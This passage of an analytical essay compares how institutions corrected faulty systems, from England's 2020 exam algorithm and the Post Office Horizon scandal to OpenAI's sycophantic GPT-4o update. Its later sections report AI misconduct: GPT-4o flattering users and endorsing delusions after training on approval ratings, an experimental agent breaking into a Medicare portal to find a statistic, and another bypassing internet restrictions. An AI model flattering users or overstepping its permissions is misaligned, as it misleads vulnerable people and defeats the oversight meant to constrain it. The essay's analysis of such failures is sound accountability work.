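| Type of school | A or above, 2019 (%) | A or above, 2020 (%) | Change (points) |
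|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

Taylor acknowledged that small classes had given private schools an advantage, but said that the model had reduced their overall lead. His claim and the table can both be correct, because he was comparing the results with teachers' predictions, while the table compares them with 2019.

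The effect on poorer students is similarly hard to sum up. Robert Halfon, who chaired the committee, cited government figures showing that the model had cut the share of poorer students with a C or better by 10.42 percentage points, against 8.34 for richer students. But Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that at A and A* the cuts were larger for better-off students. Ofqual found no sign that the process was biased against any group, but a group average hardly changes when one student, like the one in the example, loses a grade.

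### The warnings

The Royal Statistical Society wrote to Ofqual on 30 April, about three and a half months before the results. The letter, described in *RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading*, warned of possible bias in predicted grades and recommended a group of expert advisers. Ofqual set up such a group, but the society thought it had too few independent members and offered two of its own Fellows. In a letter of 14 August, Ashby and Witherspoon, the society's president and vice-president, wrote that Ofqual would consider the Fellows only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement, whose terms worried the society.

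Ofqual (2020) disputed this account, saying it had sent the society assurances about the agreement on 3 July and that the letter had caused "widespread misunderstanding". Its research director, Michelle Meadows, told MPs that only one of the group's ten members worked for an organisation linked to the exam boards, and that another sat on the society's education policy group. So Ofqual took outside advice, but it kept the features that the society later criticised. A week before the results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) objected to methods that relied mainly on rankings and schools' past results, and noted that rankings are least certain in the middle of a class.

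MPs on the Education Committee had also warned in July, in *Getting the grades they’ve earned* (2020), that the system might be inaccurate and biased against disadvantaged students. Dickens summarised their concern in *5 ways MPs believe this year’s grading system can be made fairer*, and Halfon (2020) repeated the warning in an article the day before the results.

Ofqual also knew about strong students at weak schools. One MP said it had estimated that they made up about 0.2 per cent of students. Taylor replied that Ofqual had spent much of its time on the question, but that its lawyers thought extra rules for such students would be arbitrary. Ofqual decided to rely on appeals for these students, and was considering having exam boards tell them on results day that they had a good case.

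Outsiders had little chance to find the fault themselves. Ofqual, the exams regulator, told schools in its *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) that it would publish the model's precise details only on results day, so that no school could work out its grades early. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics, supported the delay. The reason was sensible, but the delay meant no school could check its own list before the grades were final.

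### The four days

Scotland had already issued grades on 4 August that officials had adjusted in a similar way, and a week later its government restored the teachers' estimates. Critics said Scotland's model had penalised disadvantaged communities, but Taylor said Ofqual had been confident that its own did not. Williamson responded to the Scottish reversal by letting English students appeal using their results in mock exams, the practice papers they sit at school.

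Ofqual published the grades on Thursday 13 August. Students marched from Downing Street to the Department for Education. At about 3 p.m. on Saturday, Ofqual published rules for the mock appeals, having agreed the rules with the department. That evening Williamson phoned to say that the rules did not match his policy. Ofqual's board met at about 10 p.m., and Ofqual took the rules down.

Taylor said that appeals looked likely to give 85 to 90 per cent of students their teachers' grades anyway, though a few without suitable mock results might miss out. He also said the appeals would take time when university places were at stake. By Sunday evening Ofqual had decided to award the teachers' grades to everyone, and the government announced the change on Monday. Students kept the calculated grade if it was higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

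### Why the correction came so quickly

The algorithm was withdrawn quickly largely because everyone affected learned their grades on the same morning. Subpostmasters, by contrast, discovered their shortfalls one at a time and were told that nobody else had the problem. Ofqual also published aggregate results in its report of 13 August, including the share of lowered grades and a breakdown by type of school, so critics could see the pattern without error logs or a lawsuit.

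Ofqual had expected to lower many optimistic predictions, so the 39 per cent figure did not prove that the model was faulty. The individual anomalies were stronger evidence. Each school had its teachers' predictions and its final grades, and could look for students whose results made no sense. Halfon spoke of "wild anomalies" in sixth-form colleges. Because the anomalies appeared all over the country at once, MPs and journalists could compare them within hours.

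People also believed the students. Their teachers had predicted the higher grades, head teachers had signed off on the predictions, and the students, unlike the subpostmasters, did not have to explain missing money.

Finally, the government could replace the model immediately. In June, schools had submitted more than five million predicted grades across all qualifications, and Ofqual needed only to award them. University admissions also set a deadline, because a correction in October would have been too late for many students.

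England's case alone is not enough to determine which of these conditions mattered most. Scotland shared most of them and also reversed its decision within days, but the two cases are hardly independent, since English ministers had just watched Scotland's reversal.

Teachers' predictions, which replaced the algorithm's grades, were too high overall, and some schools had been stricter than others. The MP David Simmonds described a teacher who had been told that only one student could have an A* because only one had got it the year before. He said he was receiving far more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results. Public pressure quickly overturned grades that were too low, but students whose grades were too high had no reason to complain.

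### Was withdrawal simply cheap?

A sceptic could argue instead that the government withdrew the algorithm quickly because it had little to lose. It had not used the algorithm to convict anyone or collect debts, and it could blame an unprecedented year. Universities and the next year's candidates bore much of the burden of the higher grades. The Post Office, by contrast, exposed itself to quashed convictions and compensation claims when it admitted that Horizon was faulty.

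This argument has merit, but the Post Office had less to lose early on. If it had admitted in 2000 that Horizon could show false shortfalls, it would have had few convictions to answer for. Each later prosecution made the admission harder. The English algorithm was easier to withdraw partly because students exposed its faults before anyone had spent years defending it.

Robodebt is harder to explain this way, because the Australian government had counted the savings in its budget before the scheme began. Stopping it would have been expensive from the first day, even if all the recipients had received their debt letters at once. Nobody can know whether Williamson would have withdrawn the grades within four days if the Treasury had been relying on them for money.

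## OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Medicare portal breach

Ofqual could withdraw its grades within four days because schools had already submitted grades that could replace them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar advantage when one of its updates went wrong in April 2025. It had kept the previous version and began restoring it three days after it finished releasing the faulty one.

The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, flatter people. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains that a sycophantic model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by playing to the quirks of the people who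 judge its answers instead of giving better answers.

### How the training rewarded flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates models like GPT-4o. The company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. What the model learns depends on which signals the company uses and how much weight it gives each one.

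The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The update included other changes, such as to how the model used its memory of a user, and each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

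OpenAI's account gives no weights, but invented numbers show how changes that are harmless singly can cause trouble together. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. The primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' approval scores them at 0.4 and 0.9. Two changes to the training each move a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to approval:

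| Weight on primary signal | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With either change alone, training still clearly favours the honest answer, but with both it favours the flattering one. An engineer who tested each change separately would have seen nothing wrong.

### The tests and the testers

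OpenAI's automated tests of the update covered maths, coding, personality and usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that was too eager to please ordinary ones. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the tests before release measured it.

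The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this fault. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how they used the model, and the new reward signal had trained the model to do well on the ratings. A model trained to please people will probably pass a test of whether people are pleased, just as MCAS could pass a test based on its designers' assumptions about pilots.

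OpenAI's own specialists also tried the model, in sessions that the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The update had good test results, and the company released it despite these concerns. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have told managers exactly what was wrong with the update, so their decision is easier to understand than that of the Australian officials who ignored a specific legal objection to averaging. But OpenAI held these sessions to catch problems that its automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so good results on those tests were a weak reason to overrule the testers.

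### The rollback

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from feedback and early use that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it started restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

As with the exam grades, the fault affected many people at once, and anyone could recognise it from a single absurd answer. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had to discover it for themselves. The users flattery could harm most, such as people whose delusions the chatbot was confirming, were probably also the least likely to complain.

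In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback but did not mention the testers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called this explanation "relatively thin" but welcomed the second, published on 2 May, and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. Eight days after the release began, the public therefore knew that some of OpenAI's staff had had doubts and that the company had overruled them. By contrast, the Post Office took almost six years after a repair to acknowledge one Horizon bug. However, the account of the GPT‑4o release is OpenAI's own and lacks the kind of emails and minutes that investigators obtained about Robodebt and the 737 MAX.

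OpenAI promised to test models for sycophancy and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the metrics looked good.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The rollback removed one update, but the earlier version of GPT-4o also had a reputation for pleasing people. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and some had grown attached to GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Within days the company restored it for paying subscribers.

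In the earlier cases, the people a system harmed wanted it stopped, and officials or managers resisted. With GPT-4o, customers pressed the company to keep the system. OpenAI (2026) has since explained that some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Ignoring them could have cost the company money, because subscribers can cancel. OpenAI did not give revenue as its reason, but it brought the model back only for paying users. Much like the thumbs-up signal, the protest showed what users liked but not whether it was good for them.

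This is not a strong example of a failed correction, since OpenAI introduced GPT-5 as a better model rather than a fix for GPT-4o's faults. Warmth is also different from flattery, and people who used GPT-4o for ordinary work had good reason to object when OpenAI removed it.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide, alleged in *Raine v. OpenAI* that GPT-4o had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility. Adam died about two weeks before the April update, so rolling back that update could not have corrected the fault his parents allege. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

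On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did. Only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. If OpenAI still had 500 million weekly users, this would be half a million people, although a weekly total is not quite comparable with a daily share. The percentage probably understates demand, because OpenAI had restored the model only for subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to recreate the model themselves. It remained available through OpenAI's API, the service that lets programmers use OpenAI's models in their own software.

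OpenAI explained the retirement of GPT-4o by saying that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 and that it had used feedback from GPT-4o's supporters to improve the personality of its newer models. It did not cite sycophancy or the lawsuits. Users could now adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT was. Giving customers more of what they liked about the old model had made it easier to remove. Usage figures cannot show whether the newer models were also less sycophantic.

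### The agent in the Medicare portal

Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, but nobody in Australia noticed OpenAI's next serious failure. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI model gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, which also runs the welfare system, operates the portal.

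IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the company's account. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model internally, without all the safeguards of its public products. It had asked the model to use published statistics to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model had difficulty finding the figure, it discovered a way into the portal's private area and read internal files in search of it. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read anyone's medical records.

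Unlike Horizon or MCAS, this system was pursuing a goal and went around an obstacle to reach it. The breach still seems to fit the definition of a non-adversarial failure, because the model was trying to obtain a statistic and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it tried to hide its actions or prevent anyone from stopping it. But the accounts do not establish whether the model knew that OpenAI would not have wanted it to enter the portal, knowledge that Shah and colleagues' definitions require for misalignment but not for a mistake.

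### Twelve weeks before the government heard

In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where AI developers store and share code. The company then reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and found the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach, it emailed Services Australia at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public.

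Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. The agency's staff checked the inbox once a day and did not see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the incident until nine days after the email. By then government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public in late September.

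OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again on 6 October at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney, telling the committee, "Our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). Kwon said OpenAI had delayed partly because it wanted to understand more of the facts first (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He also said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter to raise with their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

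Both reasons are plausible, and neither requires that anyone wanted to hide the breach. But the notice was still inaccurate after the extra four weeks. OpenAI wrote in the September email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, the passwords or keys that give access to a system. Its later public account listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. During those four weeks, somebody else could also have used the weakness in the government system, which OpenAI knew about and the people running the system did not.

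Kwon agreed that without the email the breach might never have been discovered. The Australian government therefore depended on OpenAI's records much as subpostmasters had depended on Fujitsu's. Unlike Fujitsu, however, OpenAI searched its records for victims and contacted them. By the time of the hearing it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it said it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the review.

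OpenAI also now intends to notify affected organisations immediately, even if it has only partial information. Kwon told the committee that the week before, OpenAI had reported another breach to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. The company has replaced live internet access in these training environments with stored copies of web pages, and it monitors training in real time. It claims that its present monitoring would have caught the June breach. The quick report to New South Wales gives this some support, though it is only one case.

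OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome mandatory reporting of such incidents, a rule the government was considering. As The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* noted, the company is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, so it has an interest in good relations with the government. That interest does not make the rule a bad idea, because with a legal deadline, a developer whose system had broken into someone else's could no longer choose when to tell them.

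### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI was much quicker to stop its own work. On 18 August it announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach before it announced the pause, and it restarted the large run almost two weeks before it told Services Australia.

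The problem recurred after the pause. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and within days paused all other training and evaluation in which its most capable models use tools. It promised to resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The incident suggests that the safeguards OpenAI had added by August were not enough, but that its staff were catching such behaviour much sooner than in June.

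Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. OpenAI had released an update in April 2025 despite its testers' unease, so the decision is good evidence that a developer can hold back a product when its own tests go badly.

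Holding back an unreleased model is easier than withdrawing one that people use, because no customer loses anything. GPT-4o's subscribers did stand to lose a model they used, and OpenAI gave way to them within days. The pauses also came after the attack on Hugging Face had become public, when continuing as before would have been hard to defend. No regulator ordered either pause, so it was up to OpenAI to judge when its safeguards were good enough to resume.

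## What the cases share: separated complaints, escalating commitment and concealment

OpenAI's staff began withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update four days after they started releasing it. The Post Office went on defending Horizon for about 20 years after Fujitsu employees first found that it could show false losses. The other five systems fall in between:

| System | First recorded warning | Stopped | Time between | Who forced the stop |
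|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999, before the rollout (Fujitsu employees) | December 2019, when the High Court ruled on its faults (a version still runs) | About 20 years | 555 claimants, through the High Court |
| Robodebt | 7 November 2014 (a Social Services official) | November 2019 | 5 years | The Solicitor-General's advice and a Federal Court case |
| MCAS | December 2015 (a Boeing engineer) | March 2019 | 3 years 3 months | Foreign regulators, then the FAA, after a second crash |
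| MiDAS's automatic fraud findings | August 2015 (agency staff) | August 2015 | Under a month, but 22 months after launch | The agency's own staff |
| The Dutch all-or-nothing rule | 2012 (reports reaching ministers) | December 2019 | About 7 years | A lawyer, MPs, journalists and the Council of State |
| England's exam algorithm | 30 April 2020 (Royal Statistical Society) | 17 August 2020 | 3½ months, but 4 days after the results | Students, schools and MPs |
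| GPT-4o update | April 2025 (OpenAI's testers) | 28 April 2025 | Probably weeks at most | OpenAI, after users complained |

Some of these dates are debatable, because investigators can find an early warning only if someone recorded it and the record survived. Robodebt's first warning has an exact date because two inquiries read the emails, whereas the only account of the OpenAI testers' doubts comes from OpenAI. Counting from Boeing's simulator test of November 2012 would add three years to the MCAS figure, but that test used a milder version of the software. Stephen Geskey said he had advised against Michigan's fraud rules, but the court could not establish when.

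Even so, in five of the seven cases somebody raised the problem before the system went into full use, so an explanation of the delays has to cover what happened after those warnings.

### How one complaint differs from seventy

Separating complaints can hide a fault even from honest, attentive people. Suppose a company has 14,000 branches and about 14 serious shortfalls in a normal year, all caused by theft or mistakes. New software then adds 56 false ones, making 70. Each regional manager looks after 70 branches.

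| | Sound software | Faulty software |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfalls a regional manager expects in a year | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Chance that the manager sees none | 93% | 70% |
| Shortfalls that head office sees in a year | 14 | 70 |

The percentages are calculated as if shortfalls occurred at random across branches. Most managers would see nothing unusual in a normal or a faulty year. A manager who did see one shortfall would have only weak evidence against the software, because a single shortfall is about four times as likely in a faulty year as in a normal one. If she had put the chance of faulty software at 1 in 100, she should raise it to about 4 in 100. She could reasonably suspect the subpostmaster, and in a normal year she would be right, but managers who reasoned this way in a faulty year would be wrong four times out of five.

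Head office would not have this difficulty. The normal variation in a count like this is roughly its square root, so a company that expects 14 shortfalls will usually see between about 10 and 18. Seventy is about 15 standard deviations above the expected number. Even a fault that hit only 14 branches, the number Gareth Jenkins counted for the suspense account bug, would double the total and put it almost four standard deviations above what was expected.

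The total can show that something has changed but not what. An executive might conclude that the new software was catching thefts that the old paper accounts had missed. To test this, the company could introduce the software in stages and compare branches with and without it, or check a sample of disputed shortfalls against the supplier's logs. But first, someone at head office has to keep the total and know what it is in a normal year.

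Horizon fits this example best, because the Post Office brought the prosecutions and could count them itself. Dutch ministers heard about parents one childcare provider at a time, and Australia's Department of Human Services tracked its tribunal losses separately for online and manual debts.

Counting would have helped much less with MCAS, because the fault was rare and each instance could kill everyone on board. By the time there were enough events to count, hundreds of people were dead. Boeing had to find the fault by analysis, and its engineers had already asked the right questions.

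The separation of complaints also does not explain what people did once they could see several together. Fujitsu's support staff had a log of known errors. By late 2013 the Post Office had received 150 applications to its mediation scheme, and in 2015 it shut down the scheme's working group.

### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists have a possible explanation for this kind of persistence. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students play an executive at a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get US$10 million for research and development, while the others learned that someone else had made the choice. All of them then read five years of results, which showed half the students that the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and showed the other half the opposite. They then divided another US$20 million between the divisions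 however they liked.

Students who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8 per cent of the new money, or about US$13 million, into their original division when it had done badly, but only 46 per cent, or about US$9.2 million, when it had done well. Staw argued that people spend more on a failing choice to justify having made it.

Hundreds of researchers have since studied the idea. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (2012), Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues compared the competing explanations using meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies. They thought nobody had investigated these explanations systematically in over 35 years of research. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments on sunk costs, meaning money already spent that cannot be recovered. Sunk costs had a large effect on whether people continued a project, and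 the effect was stronger for IT projects. That seems directly relevant to Horizon, although the experiments were about funding a failing project, whereas the Post Office was mostly defending a system it had already bought.

Staw's own experiment has not replicated well. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) used his case materials but changed the decision from research to advertising or product design. Across seven comparisons, 365 students reinvested an average of 54.1 per cent of the money after bad results and 55.2 per cent after good ones. In five of the seven, the difference was in the opposite direction to Staw's. The paper also mentions an earlier attempt to repeat the condition in which Staw had found the strongest effect. Its 96 participants reinvested 46 per cent after bad results, compared with 64.8 per cent in Staw's experiment.

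Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers gave a Polish translation of Staw's text to 365 people, about 50 per cent more than Staw's sample. They reported in Economics and Business Review (2021) that participants gave more money to whichever division was doing better, whether or not they had made the first decision themselves. They left out a step in which Staw's students explained their first choice in writing. This could matter, since people may become more committed to a decision they have had to defend, but Armstrong and his colleagues kept that step and still found little escalation.

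Other results are more favourable to Staw. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found "partial support" for his article. In Martens and Orzen's economics experiment, *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021), participants reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's replication database lists one mixed result and one failed replication, but it leaves out the 1993 experiments. Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but the evidence doesn't support expecting Staw's 19-point gap to recur reliably.

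The design has a more basic problem. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that Staw's students did not have enough information to know which division was the better investment, so reinvesting in the weaker one was not necessarily a mistake. In one of that team's own experiments, 61 per cent of the students said they would have liked more information. The Robodebt officials had better information, because their own lawyers had told them what was wrong.

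A student spending imaginary money also harms nobody by continuing. Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020), in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, found in one experiment that past investment influenced people less when continuing would hurt others. On that evidence, escalation should have been weaker at the Post Office or Human Services than in the laboratory. One reason it might not have been is that the people in charge did not think they were harming anyone innocent. A manager who believed that subpostmasters were stealing would have seen prosecuting them as justice.

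The cases offer a rough test of Staw's idea. If people persist because they made the original decision, their successors should find it easier to stop. Robodebt ran for about two more years after Renée Leon took over Human Services in 2017, and Menno Snel, who inherited the Dutch benefits scandal, at first believed that his predecessor's department had dealt with it. But both relied on briefings from longer-serving staff, so they were not judging the schemes entirely afresh. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, a study by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon in a working organisation, found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone other than the person who made the first.

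A sensible fear of liability can also look like escalation. The money that Staw's students had spent was gone whatever they did next, so it should not have affected their decision. The Post Office's past prosecutions were different, because admitting that Horizon was faulty would have reopened them. A manager with no psychological bias who cared only about the organisation's finances over the next few years might have kept denying the fault.

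### Normalization of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different account of how organisations live with a fault. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it.

Engineers had first found heat damage to an O-ring after a flight in 1981, although the design did not allow for any. They studied the damage, concluded that it was limited and that a second ring would hold if the first failed, and recommended flying again. The next flights came back safely, some with more damage. According to Vaughan, this became a cycle in which engineers found a warning sign, acknowledged the risk, reviewed the evidence and officially accepted the risk. They treated each safe landing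 as evidence for the next decision, and gradually accepted damage that would have alarmed them at the start. She called this the normalization of deviance.

The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because of the cold. The coldest earlier launch, at 53°F (12°C), had caused serious damage. NASA managers challenged the evidence because damage had also occurred on a warm day, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

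The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the discussion had covered only the flights with damage. When the commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on 3 of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer and on all 4 of the colder ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. NASA had the relevant data, but nobody had put it together, as in the example of the 14,000 branches.

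Vaughan concluded that managers had largely followed the rules, though she had expected to find them breaking rules under pressure to launch. She thought the danger came from ordinary people conforming to the standards of their workplace. The commission was less forgiving and criticised managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upwards.

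Parts of the software cases closely resemble her account. The Callendar Square fault that Anne Chambers of Fujitsu wrote about in 2006 had become routine for the people who handled it. Helpline staff dealt with so many shortfalls that one more was unremarkable. Boeing's staff knew that the alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the fleet, and scheduled the repair for three years later. Human Services officials kept calling averaging a last resort after it had become the usual method.

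Other parts of Vaughan's account do not fit these cases. Her cycle depends on people examining a warning and accepting the risk, and nobody at NASA hid the O-ring damage from the engineers who decided whether to fly. In Robodebt, Mark Withnell dropped averaging from his description of the plan after hearing an objection to it, and other officials later removed the 2014 legal advice from a reply to the Ombudsman. Officials who considered the advice harmless would have had little reason to remove it. For seven years, the Post Office did not tell convicted subpostmasters' lawyers about Simon Clarke's warning.

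Still, people can hide a practice that has come to seem normal to them. The Anti-Corruption Commission thought Withnell might have come to believe that averaging was lawful. If he had, normalization would explain his belief, and his deception would have been meant to avoid an argument.

### Would money and lies be enough?

Perhaps the cases can be explained without any of this psychology. Boeing had promised Southwest a discount if the FAA required simulator training. Human Services had promised savings that the government had already put in its budget. The Post Office sued Lee Castleton partly to defend Horizon. In each case, people with a reason to hide the fault then misled somebody who might have corrected it.

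Even persistence that looks irrational may benefit a manager. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found in *Staying the Course*, across three experiments with 3,888 participants, that observers considered people who stuck with a losing course more trustworthy and entrusted them with 29 per cent more money. A manager who rightly abandons a failing system may therefore lose standing. Armstrong and colleagues similarly note that it may suit a manager to keep supporting a bad project so that it never appears on his record as a failure.

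Incentives explain a good deal, but they have to be the incentives of individuals, because the organisations mostly lost by continuing. The Australian government had to refund money it had collected through Robodebt and pay compensation, and Boeing's 737 MAX was grounded for more than a year. An executive who foresaw this and cared about the company would have corrected the fault. Since nobody did, the people deciding must either have expected others to bear the losses or have underestimated the danger. The second possibility relies on mistaken beliefs, which is the kind of explanation that incentives were supposed to replace.

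Deception was probably essential to starting Robodebt. If the Cabinet papers of March 2015 had said that averaging needed legislation, ministers would probably have dropped the plan or sent a bill to the Senate. Deception was less important to keeping the scheme going, because the Ombudsman had received the legal warning before he published his report, and officials who read Terry Carney's ruling refunded one person and continued.

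Honest disclosure would have mattered throughout the Horizon affair. Any defendant with access to Fujitsu's error logs could have challenged the figures, which would have made it much harder for prosecutors to win. It is less clear how much disclosure would have helped with MCAS. The FAA might have insisted on training if it had known about the more powerful version, but Boeing's engineers discussed the single sensor openly among themselves and the company went ahead anyway.

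Two of the cases involved little deception or money. Ofqual stood to save nothing by using its algorithm, and it discussed strong students at weak schools before deciding to leave them to appeals. OpenAI's managers heard their testers' doubts but trusted the test results more. Both organisations released a faulty system after a warning, then withdrew it within days. Comparing them with the other cases suggests that people may disregard a warning without a bad motive, but that a bad motive may make a fault last much longer. Seven cases are too few to establish this.

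Concealment and separation also reinforce each other. The Post Office could tell a court that Horizon was reliable only because the defendant did not know about the complaints from other branches. Human Services could drop a case it had lost at the tribunal because the first tier did not publish the ruling. A lie is much harder to keep up when hundreds of people can compare what they were told, so publishing more would have helped even if it made no one more honest.

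### What differs between the cases

The kind of fault affected who could find it. Only Fujitsu and the Post Office had access to the logs that recorded Horizon's bugs, whereas anyone who read the Social Security Act closely could have found the fault in Robodebt. Before November 2018, most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Anybody could see GPT-4o's flattery.

Faults that more people could see were not always corrected sooner. Horizon's faults were the most hidden and took the longest to correct, while GPT-4o's was the most visible and was corrected fastest. But newspapers were describing Robodebt's wrong debts in January 2017, and that July a leading barrister explained publicly why averaging was unlawful. The government kept using averaging until its own Solicitor-General agreed. The Dutch rule was also public, and judges had upheld it, which made it harder to challenge than if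 officials had been hiding it.

The quick corrections also had several advantages. England's exam algorithm and the GPT-4o update each affected many people on the same day and had a replacement ready, and nobody had yet spent years defending them. Because both cases had all three advantages, comparing them does not show which mattered most.

### The cases that nobody investigates

All seven systems became notorious, and investigators or journalists then wrote about them, so the cases are almost no evidence of how often organisations correct their faults. If 1,000 organisations had a serious software fault and five ended in a public inquiry, the other 995 might have repaired the fault within a month, or half of them might still be hiding it. Someone who read only the five inquiry reports could not tell which was true.

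Quiet corrections of faulty software must be common, and the Horizon case includes some. Fujitsu wrote and tested a repair for the receipts and payments bug about a month after a subpostmaster phoned to report it. If the Post Office had told every affected branch and reviewed its prosecutions, hardly anyone outside the company would remember that bug. An account that leaves out such repairs makes institutions look worse at correcting faults than they are.

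Faults that nobody has exposed make the general record look better than it is. Some subpostmasters' convictions date from before Horizon, and the Criminal Cases Review Commission has referred only three of them to the Court of Appeal so far. It might never have looked at the Capture software if Horizon had not become a scandal. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because a different break-in led it to search billions of old runs. Nobody knows how many faults of either kind remain, so it is unclear whether the famous cases make the general record look too bad or too good.

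Selection also distorts the explanations. When insiders correct a fault promptly, no inquiry follows, so a list of inquiries will mostly contain systems that outsiders had to stop. The last column of the table would look much the same even if insiders corrected 99 faults in every 100. Inquiries that can demand emails are also better at finding lies than faults that nobody mentioned, which may make concealment seem more typical than it is. The long cases also needed a campaigner like Alan Bates, who persisted for over 20 years. Other faults may have lasted just as long without being reported on because their victims had no such campaigner.

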